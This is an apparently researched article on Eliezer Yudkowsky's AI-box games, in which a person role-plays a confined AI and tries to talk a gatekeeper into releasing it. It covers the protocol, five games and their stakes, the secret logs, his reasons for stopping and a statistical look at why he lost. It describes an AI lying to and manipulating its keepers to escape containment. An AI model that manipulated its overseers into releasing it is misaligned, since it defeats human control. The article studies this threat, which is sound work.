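# Yudkowsky's AI-box games for money: the record, the losses and why he stopped

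## What is the AI-box game, and how did the first two games go?

In the AI-box game, two people type to each other over a private chat channel. The AI player speaks as an artificial intelligence confined to a computer and tries to persuade the other player, the gatekeeper, to release it. The gatekeeper wins by keeping it in. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer on the dangers of advanced AI, started the game in 2002 and called it the AI-Box Experiment. He played the AI twice that year, staking $10 and then $20 of his own money, and got out both times. He later played three more games, reportedly for thousands of dollars, and then stopped.

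Boxing an AI is a proposal for keeping such a machine safe by confining it and limiting its contact with the world. Its builders run it on sealed hardware, leave it a single channel for talking to them, and open nothing else until they trust it. A program that can only put text on a screen can't move money, run a laboratory or copy itself to another machine, however clever it is. It would need a person to do anything outside the box for it, so the safety of the arrangement depends on whether that person can keep refusing.

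### The disagreement

Yudkowsky's page of rules opens with a dialogue between two unnamed people. One argues for keeping an AI in a box. The other doubts that this would work on a "transhuman" AI, one that thinks faster and better than any human, because it would simply convince its keepers to open the box. The advocate replies that a keeper can always say no, and that no words he can imagine would change his mind. The doubter then offers to play the AI and promises to pay $10 if he fails.

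Neither side disputes that the keeper is physically able to type "no" forever. The doubter claims that after enough conversation the keeper would no longer want to. The advocate's failure to imagine a persuasive argument doesn't prove much either. Yudkowsky has since written that when people can't think of anything that would convince them, they have only failed to find such an argument so far, and one may still exist.

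Yudkowsky announced the first two games and the new rules on 6 July 2002 to SL4, a mailing list for people interested in smarter-than-human intelligence, under the title *AI-Box Experiments*. A subscriber named Michael Wiik called the protocol ridiculous and asked what it could prove. Yudkowsky (2002) replied the next day in *Re: AI-Box Experiments*. He attacked other people's plan to build an AI and hold it until it convinced them that it was Friendly, his word for an AI that is safe and means well. Under that plan, the AI gets out by persuading its keepers. He asserted that an AI could influence the minds of the people around it however good the digital and physical security was, and he intended the game to show that people who thought themselves immune were wrong.

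Colin Hales, also on the list, doubted that an AI able to understand its jailer well enough to argue its way out would ever be in the box to begin with. Yudkowsky mostly agreed in another message of 7 July 2002, but he expected people to keep arguing for a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or for letting the AI learn about the world before confining it. He thought none of this would matter if someone could clearly demonstrate that humans can't keep the AI in.

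A person had to play the AI because no machine could yet out-argue skilled people by text chat. The experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), where machines did so, were more than two decades away. If an ordinary human can talk his way past someone who has resolved to refuse, a mind much better than a human's presumably can too.

### The rules

Before the 2002 games, the players had agreed on only two things, secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote the full protocol after the second game, as a guide for anyone who wanted to run another. He reports that he had voluntarily followed the AI player's half in both games. His only comment on the gatekeeper's half is that he wishes he had thought to specify it.

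The game has one AI player and one gatekeeper, who plays a single character with both the power and the recognised right to open the box. Yudkowsky concedes that a real AI might well escape by persuading a night janitor with a cellphone, but the dispute was over the resolve of someone in charge. By default, the gatekeeper's character knows the AI project intimately. The gatekeeper may make the AI player answer "advice" from imaginary friends, but he may not consult real friends during the game or make the AI player argue with an imaginary committee. Yudkowsky listed committees of gatekeepers among the variants that others might try, and said he didn't have the time for them himself.

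The players communicate only by text because the game tests the claim that a superhuman mind could take over a human one "through a text-only terminal". Yudkowsky recommends IRC, an early internet chat system, and has the gatekeeper open the channel and make it secret and invitation-only.

The gatekeeper has to talk with the AI player for an agreed minimum time, which Yudkowsky recommended be at least two hours. He can't turn away from the screen and listen to classical music. He can't announce that he will destroy the hardware at the first argument for freedom, since that would end the game before it began. He also can't win by making impossible demands. If he demands a cure for cancer before he releases anything, the AI player may reply that here is the cure, and within the game it is a real one. If he wants a week to think, the AI player may skip the story ahead by a week and resume the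 conversation. These rules stop the gatekeeper from winning by not listening. The boxing advocate had said that he could hear the machine out and still refuse, and the game can't test that claim unless the gatekeeper listens.

The gatekeeper may resist however he likes, as long as he keeps talking. He can argue logically or illogically, or simply refuse to be convinced. He can also drop out of character and say that he is chatting with a man called Eliezer and that no AI exists. The AI player decides the result of any test inside the story, so a gatekeeper who inspects the machine's source code sees whatever the AI player tells him he sees, but he doesn't have to care. If the players disagree about what the protocol permits, the gatekeeper decides.

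The AI player may lie, manipulate and ignore the usual ethics of persuasion, because a real AI's keepers couldn't count on its honesty. Even if he telephones the gatekeeper outside the chat to vouch for the AI's good faith, the call may be another tactic. If a real emergency arises and the players need to trust each other, he can concede. He can't use real-world bribes or threats. In Yudkowsky's illustration, the AI may offer "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain", but the human playing it can't offer $100 after the game or hire thugs. Those methods might well get a gatekeeper to say yes, but they wouldn't show what an AI could achieve from inside a box with words alone.

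The gatekeeper must also voluntarily decide to release the AI. Tricking him into typing "You are out" in answer to some other question doesn't count. Neither does a partial escape, even one that a real AI could obviously exploit, such as when the gatekeeper accepts the blueprint for a nanoscale factory or grants an internet connection he believes is input-only.

The losing player, whether gatekeeper or AI, reports the result. A gatekeeper who has released the AI says so on a public forum, with a digital signature if he has one. Wiik had objected that the AI player might lie, even in promising to keep the rules. Yudkowsky replied that the AI player would gain little by lying, because he hasn't won unless the gatekeeper himself posts that he let the AI out. He added that an AI player who could get the gatekeeper to consent to a breach of the rules would have shown something by that alone.

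If the AI player fails to get out, he pays the gatekeeper a small sum, which Yudkowsky calls the handicap. This is the only material stake under the protocol. A gatekeeper who holds firm collects the money, and one who gives in pays nothing. Yudkowsky mentioned an even bet, in which the gatekeeper could also lose money, as "a more severe handicap" for the AI player, but wondered why the AI player would need one.

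### Why the conversations stay secret

Neither player may ever reveal anything about the game except its outcome, unless both agree. This is partly so that both can play as hard as they like. Because nobody else will read the log, the AI player needn't be embarrassed about using trickery, or the gatekeeper about being obstinate.

Yudkowsky kept the logs secret mainly because of how readers would react to them. When a list member asked to see them, he replied on 9 July 2002 that secrecy was "part of the point". He expected readers of a transcript to say that they wouldn't have fallen for that. A log shows one line of persuasion that worked on one person, and almost any reader could find the place where he would have held out, then conclude that he was safe. But the claim in dispute covers every argument a superhuman mind might find, including ones fitted to that particular reader. Yudkowsky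 reasoned that if people don't know what happened to the gatekeeper, they will have a harder time convincing themselves that it couldn't happen to them. He also joked that he didn't want anyone else to have "the human root password", a reference to the password that gives complete control of a computer.

The reasoning for secrecy is coherent, because a sceptic can't easily explain away a result without seeing how it came about. But nobody else can judge how it came about either, and most of the later doubts about the games stem from this.

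### A game tilted against the AI player

In theory, the gatekeeper should never lose. He doesn't need an argument, only to keep refusing until time runs out. He also rules on disputes and earns a little money if he refuses. A commenter on the Something Awful forums said that he could type "No" every few minutes for two hours while reading other web pages. The protocol would allow the repeated "No", though not the divided attention. *AI-box experiment*, a wiki article generally hostile to Yudkowsky, concedes that the setup is so unfavorable to the AI player that consistent success would strongly support his claim. It adds that a real confined AI would have far longer than two hours and would need to succeed only once.

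Yudkowsky didn't mind that the game was uneven. When Anders Sandberg, another subscriber, suggested trying the scenario with his gaming group, Yudkowsky asked him on 8 July 2002 to label the results as role-playing, where both sides should have a fair chance. In Yudkowsky's version, the players are trying to settle a disputed question, and he would have accepted it as a fair answer if the AI's side had turned out to have no chance at all.

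### Russell and McFadzean

The first game took place in March 2002, with Nathan Russell as gatekeeper and a handicap of $10, and Russell let the AI out. Yudkowsky later said the challenge grew out of a conversation he had already had many times, with someone who found it hard to imagine being talked out of a firm resolution.

David McFadzean played in July 2002 for $20. He knew that Russell had let the AI out but didn't regard that as proof of anything. Yudkowsky asked him whether he believed that a transhuman AI couldn't persuade him. After some serious thought, McFadzean said he couldn't imagine anything even such an AI could say that would get him to let it out, but he let it out too. Yudkowsky estimated on 8 July 2002 that the game had lasted about four hours. The gatekeeper has to listen for only two hours, and the AI player may continue for as long as the gatekeeper is willing to stay,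 so McFadzean could have stopped about halfway through and collected his $20.

Yudkowsky would have paid each gatekeeper a small sum if he had lost, but he won and paid nothing. The gatekeepers had put up no money of their own, so they gave up only the sum they would have received for refusing. The handicap therefore gave them a mild reason to refuse but hardly tested their resistance under pressure.

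The evidence that both men released the AI includes their own messages to SL4, which the wiki article cites. Russell's is dated 8 March 2002 and McFadzean's 5 July. Still, these are only two games, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". His stated policy in 2002 was to play only against people who advocated boxing as a way to contain a transhuman AI and who said they couldn't imagine how one would persuade them. That suits a game meant to challenge a particular belief, but the results don't show how other people would have fared.

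Yudkowsky has disclosed one thing about his method. Someone noticed that he was reading Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, and posted a topic called "Ask Eliezer Yudkowsky", which other users voted onto the front page. He felt obliged to say something, and wrote that there was no super-clever special trick and that he "just did it the hard way". He has also said that he didn't bribe the other player or otherwise violate the spirit of the experiment.

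### Finney's proposal

The most useful criticism in 2002 came from Hal Finney, a cryptographer. In *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, Finney (2002) called the games fascinating and said he would never have believed that people with a seemingly firm commitment could change their minds in two hours. (This remark prompted Yudkowsky's correction about the four.) Finney then asked how firm the commitment had been. The gatekeepers had said they were determined to keep the AI in, but he wanted to know why, and what they imagined would happen if they gave way. A gatekeeper who has never worked out his reasons for refusing may be easy to persuade, and his giving way would be weak evidence about people who have worked out theirs.

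Finney suggested that the gatekeeper hold a public conversation before the game. Third parties would question him and offer him further reasons for keeping the box shut, and anyone could read the transcript. The game itself would stay secret. Readers would know how convinced the gatekeeper had been beforehand, and would be more impressed if he changed his mind. Yudkowsky called this "a very interesting point" and said he would suggest it the next time he set up the experiment. He put Finney's paragraph on the protocol page, under recommendations from readers.

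## What is known about the three games played for money?

Most of what is public about the three later games comes from one paragraph by Yudkowsky, near the end of *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (October 2008), an essay about attempting problems that look hopeless. The AI-box game is his main example, and until that paragraph he mentions only the two wins of 2002. He then says that he played three more games and never got around to adding them to his page of rules. The other details come from online comments by Yudkowsky, two of the gatekeepers and various readers.

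By Yudkowsky's account, people began offering him thousands of dollars to play. He gives the example of someone who promises to pay $5,000 if Yudkowsky can persuade him to let the AI out. The money tempted him, so he checked whether the challengers could afford to lose it and then played three games. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped. In the essay, he doesn't name the gatekeepers or say when they played, how much each had offered or how he checked their finances.

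### The gatekeeper's money

In the $5,000 example, a gatekeeper would lose $5,000 if he gave in and would neither gain nor lose money if he refused. Nathan Russell had only passed up $10 by giving in.

Yudkowsky had stood to win no money in 2002. He could now win a large sum, and under the terms of his example he risked none of his own money.

Yudkowsky may have risked some money in practice, because it isn't clear whether he still owed a handicap when he lost the last two games. His protocol allowed no other material stake, but that restriction appears among the rules against bribes and threats. A gatekeeper who pledges his own money has another reason to refuse to let the AI out, which is the opposite of a bribe's effect.

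One reader of the essay offered to play as gatekeeper, betting $2,000 against $100 from Yudkowsky. The reader guessed that Yudkowsky was no longer interested, and as far as anyone knows, that was correct.

### Curious people

The challengers' beliefs also differed from those of the 2002 gatekeepers. Yudkowsky thought the challengers were just curious and not sincerely convinced that even a transhuman AI couldn't get past them. David McFadzean, one of the 2002 gatekeepers, had told him before playing that he couldn't imagine how such an AI could get past him.

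If someone who shares McFadzean's conviction gives in to a mere human, he learns that he was wrong about himself. Someone who already expects a superhuman AI to succeed can learn only whether Yudkowsky in particular can persuade him.

The reader who offered $2,000 was in this second position. This reader thought that a real transhuman AI would very probably succeed but doubted that Yudkowsky could in a "toy situation", and admitted to not being a perfect candidate for that reason. Yudkowsky's description suggests that the people he did play held similar views, but it is only his impression of the challengers as a group.

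Money seems to have mattered more than belief in deciding who could play. In *Discussion*, a later thread on the rationality and AI site LessWrong about Yudkowsky's accomplishments, one commenter assumed that gatekeepers had to be from the AI research community. Another replied that the main qualification had been a willingness to put up enough money to get Yudkowsky to play. This commenter called it a clever fundraising technique and thought that playing for small sums would have set a bad precedent.

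That fits with Yudkowsky's admission that he was tempted. The word "fundraising" suggests that he meant the winnings for a cause, perhaps the Singularity Institute, where he was a research fellow. But he doesn't say so, and he may have planned to keep them.

### Shulman, Wallace and D. Alex

The same LessWrong thread lists all five games, with Carl Shulman as the third gatekeeper, Russell Wallace as the fourth and D. Alex as the fifth. One commenter recalled that Shulman had let the AI out and that two other people hadn't, found this "a little suspicious" without being able to say why, and asked for corrections.

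Shulman, a researcher who has written about the risks of advanced AI, has confirmed his part. In *Discussion* he contrasts his own attitude to the money with that of "Russell and D. Alex", which supports the list's names for the other two players. In 2013 he told Yudkowsky in another LessWrong thread that his game had been the one success out of three and had come before the two losses, which matches the order Yudkowsky gave in 2008.

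Wallace confirmed his result in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He said he couldn't discuss specifics, but that there had been no cheap tricks and both players had followed the spirit as well as the letter of the protocol. He also said he had taken the question of whether to release the AI seriously throughout, and had never been on the verge of releasing it. The wiki article *AI-box experiment* quotes this last remark and identifies him as one of the two gatekeepers who won.

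Ron Garret, another commenter, had been arguing that nobody should trust an experiment whose data are secret. He asked how anyone could know that Wallace was a real person and not a persona of Yudkowsky's. Wallace replied, half-jokingly, that he hadn't let the AI out. This is a reasonable answer, because someone who invents gatekeepers to make himself look persuasive has little reason to invent one who beats him, though a careful hoaxer might include a defeat for realism.

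There is less evidence about D. Alex, whose name comes from the list and Shulman's comment. Yudkowsky's account implies that a second gatekeeper refused to let the AI out, but he doesn't name that person.

The wiki article alleges that Yudkowsky beat "his own acolytes" and lost to outsiders. This has some basis in Shulman's case. A commenter in *Discussion* who was unaffiliated with the Singularity Institute thought their own defeat would be stronger evidence than Shulman's, which implies that Shulman had some connection with the institute, though he may not have had it when he played. Wallace was at least interested enough in Yudkowsky's work to comment on his essay, and the record doesn't show how close D. Alex was to Yudkowsky. Elsewhere, the same article calls the gatekeepers "random people who challenge Yudkowsky", which is hard to reconcile with calling them acolytes.

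The table combines the 2002 games with what these people have reported about the later ones.

| Game | Date | Gatekeeper | Sum | Who would pay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | March 2002 | Nathan Russell | $10 | Yudkowsky, if he failed to get out | AI let out |
| 2 | July 2002 | David McFadzean | $20 | Yudkowsky, if he failed to get out | AI let out |
| 3 | Unknown | Carl Shulman | Unknown; reportedly thousands of dollars | Shulman, if he let the AI out | AI let out |
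| 4 | Unknown | Russell Wallace | Unknown; reportedly thousands of dollars | Wallace, if he let the AI out | AI kept in |
| 5 | Unknown | D. Alex | Unknown; reportedly thousands of dollars | D. Alex, if the AI was let out | AI kept in |

Yudkowsky therefore got out in three of the five games. If all three later gatekeepers pledged money on the terms he describes, only Shulman would have owed him any. Neither of them has said in these accounts whether Shulman paid.

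### How much money?

Shulman recalled in *Discussion* that the outside stakes in the last three games were larger by "more than 2 orders of magnitude, I think". More than 100 times the $10 and $20 of 2002 would be above $1,000 or $2,000, which agrees with Yudkowsky's "thousands of dollars". Shulman was one of the people who had money at risk, so his recollection carries some weight, but he hedged it and gave no amount for any single game.

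Later accounts treat the $5,000 figure as more definite than Yudkowsky did. He used it to illustrate the kind of offer he was getting. The wiki article gives it as the upper limit of what his opponents bet, and a page on a personal website, also called *AI-Box Experiment*, likewise describes offers of "up to $5,000". One of the three may have staked exactly that sum, but Yudkowsky's sentence doesn't establish that, or that $5,000 was the maximum.

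In the 2013 thread, where people were discussing further games for large sums, Yudkowsky said that higher-stakes games were hard enough already and that he had been "1 for 3" on those when he stopped. He also presumed that people would be much less willing to lose the money if they hadn't offered the bet themselves. This suggests that his earlier opponents had volunteered their own stakes, as the essay also indicates. His count matches both the one he gave in 2008 and Shulman's.

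### When did they play?

The games took place between 6 July 2002, when Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that there had been two so far, and the October 2008 essay.

The anonymously written personal website gives narrower dates, placing the offers in 2004 and 2005 and Yudkowsky's decision to stop in 2005. These dates may be right, but the website's only reference for his stopping is his 2008 essay, which gives no year for any of these events. The website also says that the detailed rules were established for the three later games, although Yudkowsky had published them in July 2002. It is therefore weak evidence for a date that no participant is known to have confirmed.

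### The official page and the missing logs

Yudkowsky's own page about the experiment still lists only the games with Russell and McFadzean. According to the wiki article, he has made other changes to the page since 2002 but has never added the later results. A visitor who reads nothing else will conclude that he played twice and won twice. The reader who offered $2,000 had a similar impression, and wrote that the essay was the first they had heard of the failures.

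The omission flatters Yudkowsky, but he can't have been trying hard to hide the losses. He announced them to his own readers in an essay, in the same sentence as the later win, and repeated the score five years afterwards. Under his protocol, the losing player reports the result, so he was responsible for reporting his losses to Wallace and D. Alex, and the official page was the obvious place to do it.

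These games are less well documented than those of 2002. In his July 2002 message, Yudkowsky linked to four SL4 posts about the Russell game and three about the McFadzean game, so readers could follow what the players had said publicly at the time. The 2008 paragraph has no comparable links. It's also unclear whether he proposed Hal Finney's public interview to any of the three gatekeepers, as he had said he would.

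No transcript of any of the five games is public. Yudkowsky worried that readers would say they wouldn't have been convinced, but that worry applies less to a game he lost, since the gatekeeper wasn't convinced either. Wallace was still keeping to the agreement in 2008, when he declined to discuss specifics. As a result, outsiders can't tell whether Yudkowsky used the same approach against Wallace and Shulman, or how long either man played.

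## Why did he stop, and what did he say losing taught him?

Yudkowsky gave his reasons for stopping in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, the essay that disclosed the losses, and in a comment beneath it. In the essay, after reporting one win and two losses, he says he stopped and gives a personal reason: "I didn't like the person I turned into when I started to lose." He doesn't describe that person. He may mean how he treated a gatekeeper once he began to lose a game, or his mood afterwards.

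Yudkowsky says he made a desperate effort and lost anyway, and that both the losing and the desperation hurt. The experience "wrecked" him for that day and the next. He doesn't say whether this happened once or after each defeat.

### Abilities he thought he shouldn't practise

The comment gives ethical reasons. By then, readers were guessing how he had won. One argued that he couldn't have a general power to make people do things, because then the Singularity Institute would never have to worry about finding donors. Another answered that Yudkowsky might think it wrong to get money that way even if he could. Yudkowsky wrote that he was "once again aghast" at the number of readers who assumed he had no ethics.

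He then added that part of "the real reason" he had started the game was that he thought he had an ability he could never test in real life. He doesn't name it, but he evidently means getting people to do things by methods his ethics forbid. He wanted to know whether those methods would have worked, which would make refusing to use them a real sacrifice, or whether he was just overestimating himself. He could test this in the game because its rules let the AI player lie and manipulate.

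It also gave him practice, and this became a reason to quit, because going all-out against someone meant exercising abilities he didn't think he should be exercising. He wrote that it was fun to think in a way he had never thought before, "but that doesn't make it wise". He doesn't explain the danger. Presumably, someone who spends hours looking for whatever will break another person's resolve gets better at finding it, and may go on noticing it in ordinary conversation.

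He didn't give up that way of thinking altogether. One reader was amused and a little scared by the thought of Yudkowsky with his ethics switched off, and guessed that he could imitate a mind without any. Yudkowsky replied that he had done so with Professor Quirrell, a character in his Harry Potter fan fiction, and that he sometimes worried about all the people who found Quirrell's arguments very convincing. Writing a villain may use some of the same abilities as playing the AI, though there is no gatekeeper to persuade.

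### Informed consent

Yudkowsky's other ethical reason for stopping was that the gatekeepers probably hadn't understood what they were agreeing to. He had designed the game so that he could ethically go all-out against someone who had agreed to it, but it later occurred to him that "there wasn't really informed consent".

The gatekeepers had given some consent, since anyone who read the protocol knew that the AI player might lie and manipulate. Carl Shulman has said that he played because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods, and Russell Wallace wrote that there had been no cheap tricks. Neither man sounds aggrieved. Yudkowsky had also checked that the people who offered him thousands of dollars could afford to lose the money.

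But that check covered only their finances. To give informed consent, a gatekeeper needs some idea of what the game will be like, and earlier gatekeepers had promised not to talk about it. Yudkowsky's choice of opponents in 2002 made this worse, because people who can't imagine giving in are poor judges of how it would feel. The later challengers were more curious than convinced they would hold out, but they had no better information.

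One reader thought that choosing the right people could solve the problem. The reader had also wondered how well gatekeepers understood a conversation without the usual ethics, but pointed out that many people enjoy BDSM, which raises many of the same issues. The comparison is imperfect because partners in BDSM can discuss beforehand exactly what will happen, and either can stop it. A gatekeeper has to stay for the agreed time, and an AI player who described his plans in advance would spoil them.

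The issue came up again in 2013, when LessWrong readers were discussing games for large sums. Yudkowsky doubted that he could win against people he had approached uninvited, and added that winning would raise "certain ethical issues".

### Would he have stopped if he had kept winning?

The worries about practice and consent apply to wins at least as strongly as to losses, because successful manipulation is better practice than failed manipulation, and a gatekeeper who gives in has more to regret than one who holds out. Yet Yudkowsky kept playing after each of his three wins and stopped after two losses. If he stopped for ethical reasons, he should have stopped sooner, unless he thought of these objections late.

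Yudkowsky says that the thought about consent "occurred" to him, but he doesn't say when. Losing may have made the ethical problem harder to ignore. A player who hates to lose and has thousands of dollars to win is likely to use harsher methods when he falls behind. The defeats could therefore have shown Yudkowsky what he was willing to do to another person, which would explain why he disliked himself specifically when he started to lose. This is a guess, but it fits both of his accounts.

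A less charitable reading is that he stopped because he was losing and found better reasons afterwards, since giving up a dangerous ability is more flattering than losing twice. One sceptical commenter, who thought an innocent method could explain the wins, suggested that the "hand-wringing" over ethics might be part of an act to draw attention to Yudkowsky's cause.

I find that hard to reconcile with the order in which he gave his reasons. He gave the unflattering one in the essay and the ethical ones later, in a comment. He also described the worry about practice as only "part of the reason". He didn't rank his reasons, so the record doesn't show which mattered most to him.

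### Tuxedage's games

Another player, a LessWrong user with the pseudonym Tuxedage, had trouble with both the ethics of the game and the pain of losing. He lost as the AI in January 2013 and declared that he would never play again, because losing put him in "incredibly frustrating weird mental states". *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes two games he played later that year, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI.

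The gatekeeper who won the January game had treated it as a battle of wits for bragging rights, but afterwards decided that view was entirely wrong. He called the experience "emotionally wrecking", though he said it was probably worse for Tuxedage, and didn't expect to play gatekeeper again soon. His reaction supports Yudkowsky's worry about consent, because the experience was different from the one he had volunteered for.

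Seven months later, someone offered Tuxedage $20 to play the AI and another $40 if he won. He won, then spent nearly as long looking after the gatekeeper, SoundLogic, as he had on the game. SoundLogic thought the game was well worth $40. But when Tuxedage told him about a method he had held in reserve, SoundLogic said he would have been seriously upset with Tuxedage for a long time if he had used it. Even after winning, Tuxedage disliked how playing the AI made him feel, and he raised his price to discourage challengers.

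Two people met Tuxedage's new terms, which paid him $300 for playing and another $450 if he won. He lost to both. He wrote that the first loss "felt horrible" and affected him for days. He said that planning without regard to ethics had "trained me to think in very unpleasant ways" and that some of the tactics he invented disgusted him. His opponent in that game, Alexei, enjoyed it very much and considered the $300 well spent.

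Tuxedage then set his fee at $3,000, plus another $3,000 if he won, and hoped nobody would agree. But he kept playing, and by 30 December he had won twice more, bringing his record as the AI to three wins and three losses.

Tuxedage disliked the role even when he won, and suffered more when he lost. If Yudkowsky felt the same way, his reasons would make sense together. But Tuxedage isn't an independent case. He knew about Yudkowsky's games and had hoped to "claim prowess at this game like Eliezer does", so Yudkowsky's account may have shaped what Tuxedage expected to feel and how he described it.

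Some readers couldn't see how the game could hurt anyone. One, who claimed to be emotionally normal and fairly empathetic, was baffled that words in a chat window could cause so much distress during a fictional role-play. Another had experienced real depression after reading a book, but struggled to imagine how anyone could cause that in two hours in a person who was on guard against it. People who reason this way could easily volunteer as gatekeepers without understanding the risk.

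### What he said losing taught him

Yudkowsky discusses his defeats in the essay as part of an argument about effort. He starts with the wish to become stronger, which means steadily improving on past failures. He ranks a desperate effort above that, made as if one's life were at stake, and then an extraordinary effort, which means leaving one's training and comfort behind. The highest level is the instruction in the essay's title, to "shut up and do the impossible". By "impossible" he usually means that someone can see no way to solve a problem, not that a mathematical proof rules out a solution.

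Yudkowsky uses the AI player's position to explain why effort alone may not be enough. The gatekeeper can always say no. A player who improves with each game may need a long time to start winning, and sometimes even one failure is too many. A desperate player tries harder with the approaches he already knows, but the problem looks impossible because none of them leads to a solution. A player who tries to be extraordinary may brainstorm for five minutes, reject the wacky ideas he comes up with and feel that he has done his part.

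Yudkowsky thinks these players can too easily settle for having tried. He wants the player to aim to get out of the box and accept nothing less. The player has to fully intend to win while keeping in mind all the reasons he can't, and Yudkowsky calls the strain of doing both an "awful tension". He doesn't recommend confidence, because he thinks someone who talked himself into expecting success would just lose at the end, perhaps without having worked very hard.

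Then he reports the losses. Without them, a reader might conclude from the essay that enough resolve will solve anything. "But you can lose," he writes. "It's allowed to happen." He warns that losing hurts, if the loss is survivable, and that it wastes time and perhaps other resources. He therefore advises saving this kind of effort for "very special occasions".

His wording leaves some doubt about whether he lost despite truly trying to win. He calls his losing effort "desperate", and he had already explained that a desperate effort may not be enough, so he could mean that he pushed hard without truly setting out to win. But he also uses the defeats to warn people about attempting the impossible, which makes sense only if he thinks he did attempt it and lost.

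A later commenter drew a similar lesson from a success. They had produced a supposedly impossible result at work in two days, and their boss then kept demanding more such results without asking whether they were feasible. The commenter eventually quit a job they had enjoyed for years, and advised others to attempt the impossible only when absolutely necessary. It's one anecdote, but it supports Yudkowsky's remark that the desperation hurt as well as the losing.

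Yudkowsky also calls himself a sore loser. He isn't sure that this is a strength, but he says it's one of the things that drive him to keep at impossible problems, which in the essay mainly means building a Friendly AI. He calls the AI-box game the "least impossible impossibility" he had ever accomplished, and admits that it had never seemed impossible to him. He didn't keep playing until he won again, though, which is at least consistent with his advice to save such efforts for rare occasions.

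### What would bring him back

In October 2008, after the essay, Yudkowsky invited readers to arrange games among themselves. He said he was "out of the AI game" unless Google co-founder Larry Page wanted to try it "for a million dollars or something". This was at least partly a joke, but the sum is 200 times the $5,000 in his example of the earlier offers.

The invitation is hard to reconcile with his ethical worries. He wrote that plenty of people wanted to be gatekeepers but too few were willing to play the AI. He asked players to announce their games and bets in advance, so that others could keep count, and left the other arrangements to them. He didn't warn anyone about picking up bad habits or about a gatekeeper who might not understand what he was agreeing to. Perhaps he thought the danger came more from his own abilities than from the game.

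In 2013 Yudkowsky proposed a harder version. The gatekeeper can win at any moment by typing "AI DESTROYED", and has told his friends that he will do so as soon as the game starts. The AI player can send one sentence before that happens. Yudkowsky said he would have a decent chance of beating someone who believed in boxing, if anyone offered him "sufficiently huge stakes" to play again. A reader asked how large the stakes would have to be, alluding to the crowdfunding site Kickstarter.

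More money wouldn't make a gatekeeper better informed, or make the practice any better for Yudkowsky. If he meant these offers seriously, he thought a large enough sum could outweigh his ethical objections. Shulman thought that Yudkowsky had become overconfident from beating him, and replied that he would bet against Yudkowsky in a high-stakes game.

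## Did the money make him lose, and what do the losses show?

Carl Shulman thinks Yudkowsky lost the last two games because those gatekeepers cared about winning and Shulman hadn't. In the 2013 LessWrong thread, he told Yudkowsky that he had gone into his own game intending to be indifferent to the stakes, because he wanted to see the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with "a meaningful outside-of-game motive to win", such as money or status. Such a motive exists whatever happens in the story, so the AI player can't argue it away. In Shulman's view, beating him made Yudkowsky overconfident, and Yudkowsky then accepted challenges from people he couldn't beat.

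Shulman would also have bet on a gatekeeper who was simply eager to tell the internet that he had won. But he made an exception for people who had already put their money in escrow with a third party. He didn't say why, but perhaps someone who has already handed over the money feels less need to defend it.

### What Wallace remembers

Russell Wallace kept the AI in the box, and said he was too immersed in the game to think about the money. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2008 essay had guessed that gatekeepers with thousands of dollars to lose would win more often. Wallace replied that he wouldn't have signed up if the money had mattered more to him than playing properly and finding out what would happen.

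If Shulman and Wallace describe themselves accurately, both were curious about the game and neither was playing for the money, yet one let the AI out and the other didn't. This is some evidence against Shulman's theory. He only suspected that Wallace and D. Alex were less indifferent than he was, and Wallace's own account contradicts this in his case.

People don't always know what motivates them. Pledging thousands of dollars may make a man more stubborn even if he never thinks about the money. But the same doubt applies to Shulman's indifference, which he describes only as an intention. How D. Alex felt about the money is unknown.

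### Different people

Both the stakes and the gatekeepers changed after 2002, and Wallace may just have been harder to persuade than Shulman, whatever the stakes. He said he believed that no possible entity could get him to do arbitrary things over IRC if it had only ordinary sources of information about him. He didn't know what would happen if the AI had a copy of his mind to experiment on. His confidence was close to what Yudkowsky had looked for in his first opponents, and it doesn't fit Yudkowsky's description of the later challengers as merely curious. But David McFadzean gave in despite having been about as sure of himself.

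Large stakes can also attract a different sort of gatekeeper without affecting how anyone plays. One reader suggested that people who prize their own determination enough to risk thousands of dollars on it would eventually hit on the right thing to say. If so, Yudkowsky would have lost to the same people for $10. Separating the effect of the money from the effect of the people would require recruiting a group of gatekeepers and assigning the stakes at random, but Yudkowsky's opponents volunteered to play and offered the money themselves.

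### Chance

With only five games, the pattern could also be luck. If the stakes made no difference, and the two losses were equally likely to be any of the ten possible pairs of games, both losses would fall among the three money games in three of those pairs. Chance alone would therefore make both low-stakes games of 2002 wins 3 times in 10.

Shulman's grouping fits the results better. He would put himself with the two gatekeepers of 2002, as people who didn't care much about the stakes, and put Wallace and D. Alex in the other group. The first three all gave in and the other two both held out. Ten different pairs of gatekeepers could have been the two who held out, so chance would produce this exact split 1 time in 10. Researchers often want that chance to be 1 in 20 or less before they take a pattern seriously. With three wins in five games, no way of dividing up the gatekeepers can reach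 that.

Even 1 in 10 overstates the evidence, because Shulman offered his grouping after the results were known. Someone who waited for the results of the money games, then called every gatekeeper who gave in "indifferent" and every one who held out "motivated", would get a perfect fit whenever both of the 2002 gatekeepers gave in, whatever happened later. That raises the probability of a perfect fit back to 3 in 10. Shulman has better grounds for his grouping, since he knows something about his own state of mind, but he seems to have described it publicly only after the results.

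The result changes again if Wallace belongs with the indifferent gatekeepers, as his account suggests. D. Alex is then the only one left in the other group, and there is a 2 in 5 probability that D. Alex would be one of the two who held out by chance alone.

Yudkowsky won the first three games and lost the last two, so anything else that changed between the third game and the fourth would fit the record as well as Shulman's explanation does. Yudkowsky may have played worse after a large win, or the last two gatekeepers may have prepared more carefully. Shulman's theory is plausible because it explains how an outside motive would protect a gatekeeper, but the results add very little support.

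### Would a real gatekeeper be more like Shulman or Wallace?

When Shulman described his indifference in 2013, another reader accused him of not taking the game seriously. Shulman's character was guarding a potentially dangerous AI and so had a lot to lose, even if Shulman himself didn't.

A third reader replied that high stakes inside the story don't create high stakes outside it. A gatekeeper who plays in earnest may come to believe that releasing the AI would be best for the imaginary world, and then he has no reason to refuse. A bet gives him a reason from outside the story, so he may hold out even while thinking that his character should agree. This reader concluded that a game without real stakes is the most realistic, provided the gatekeeper can really imagine himself in the situation.

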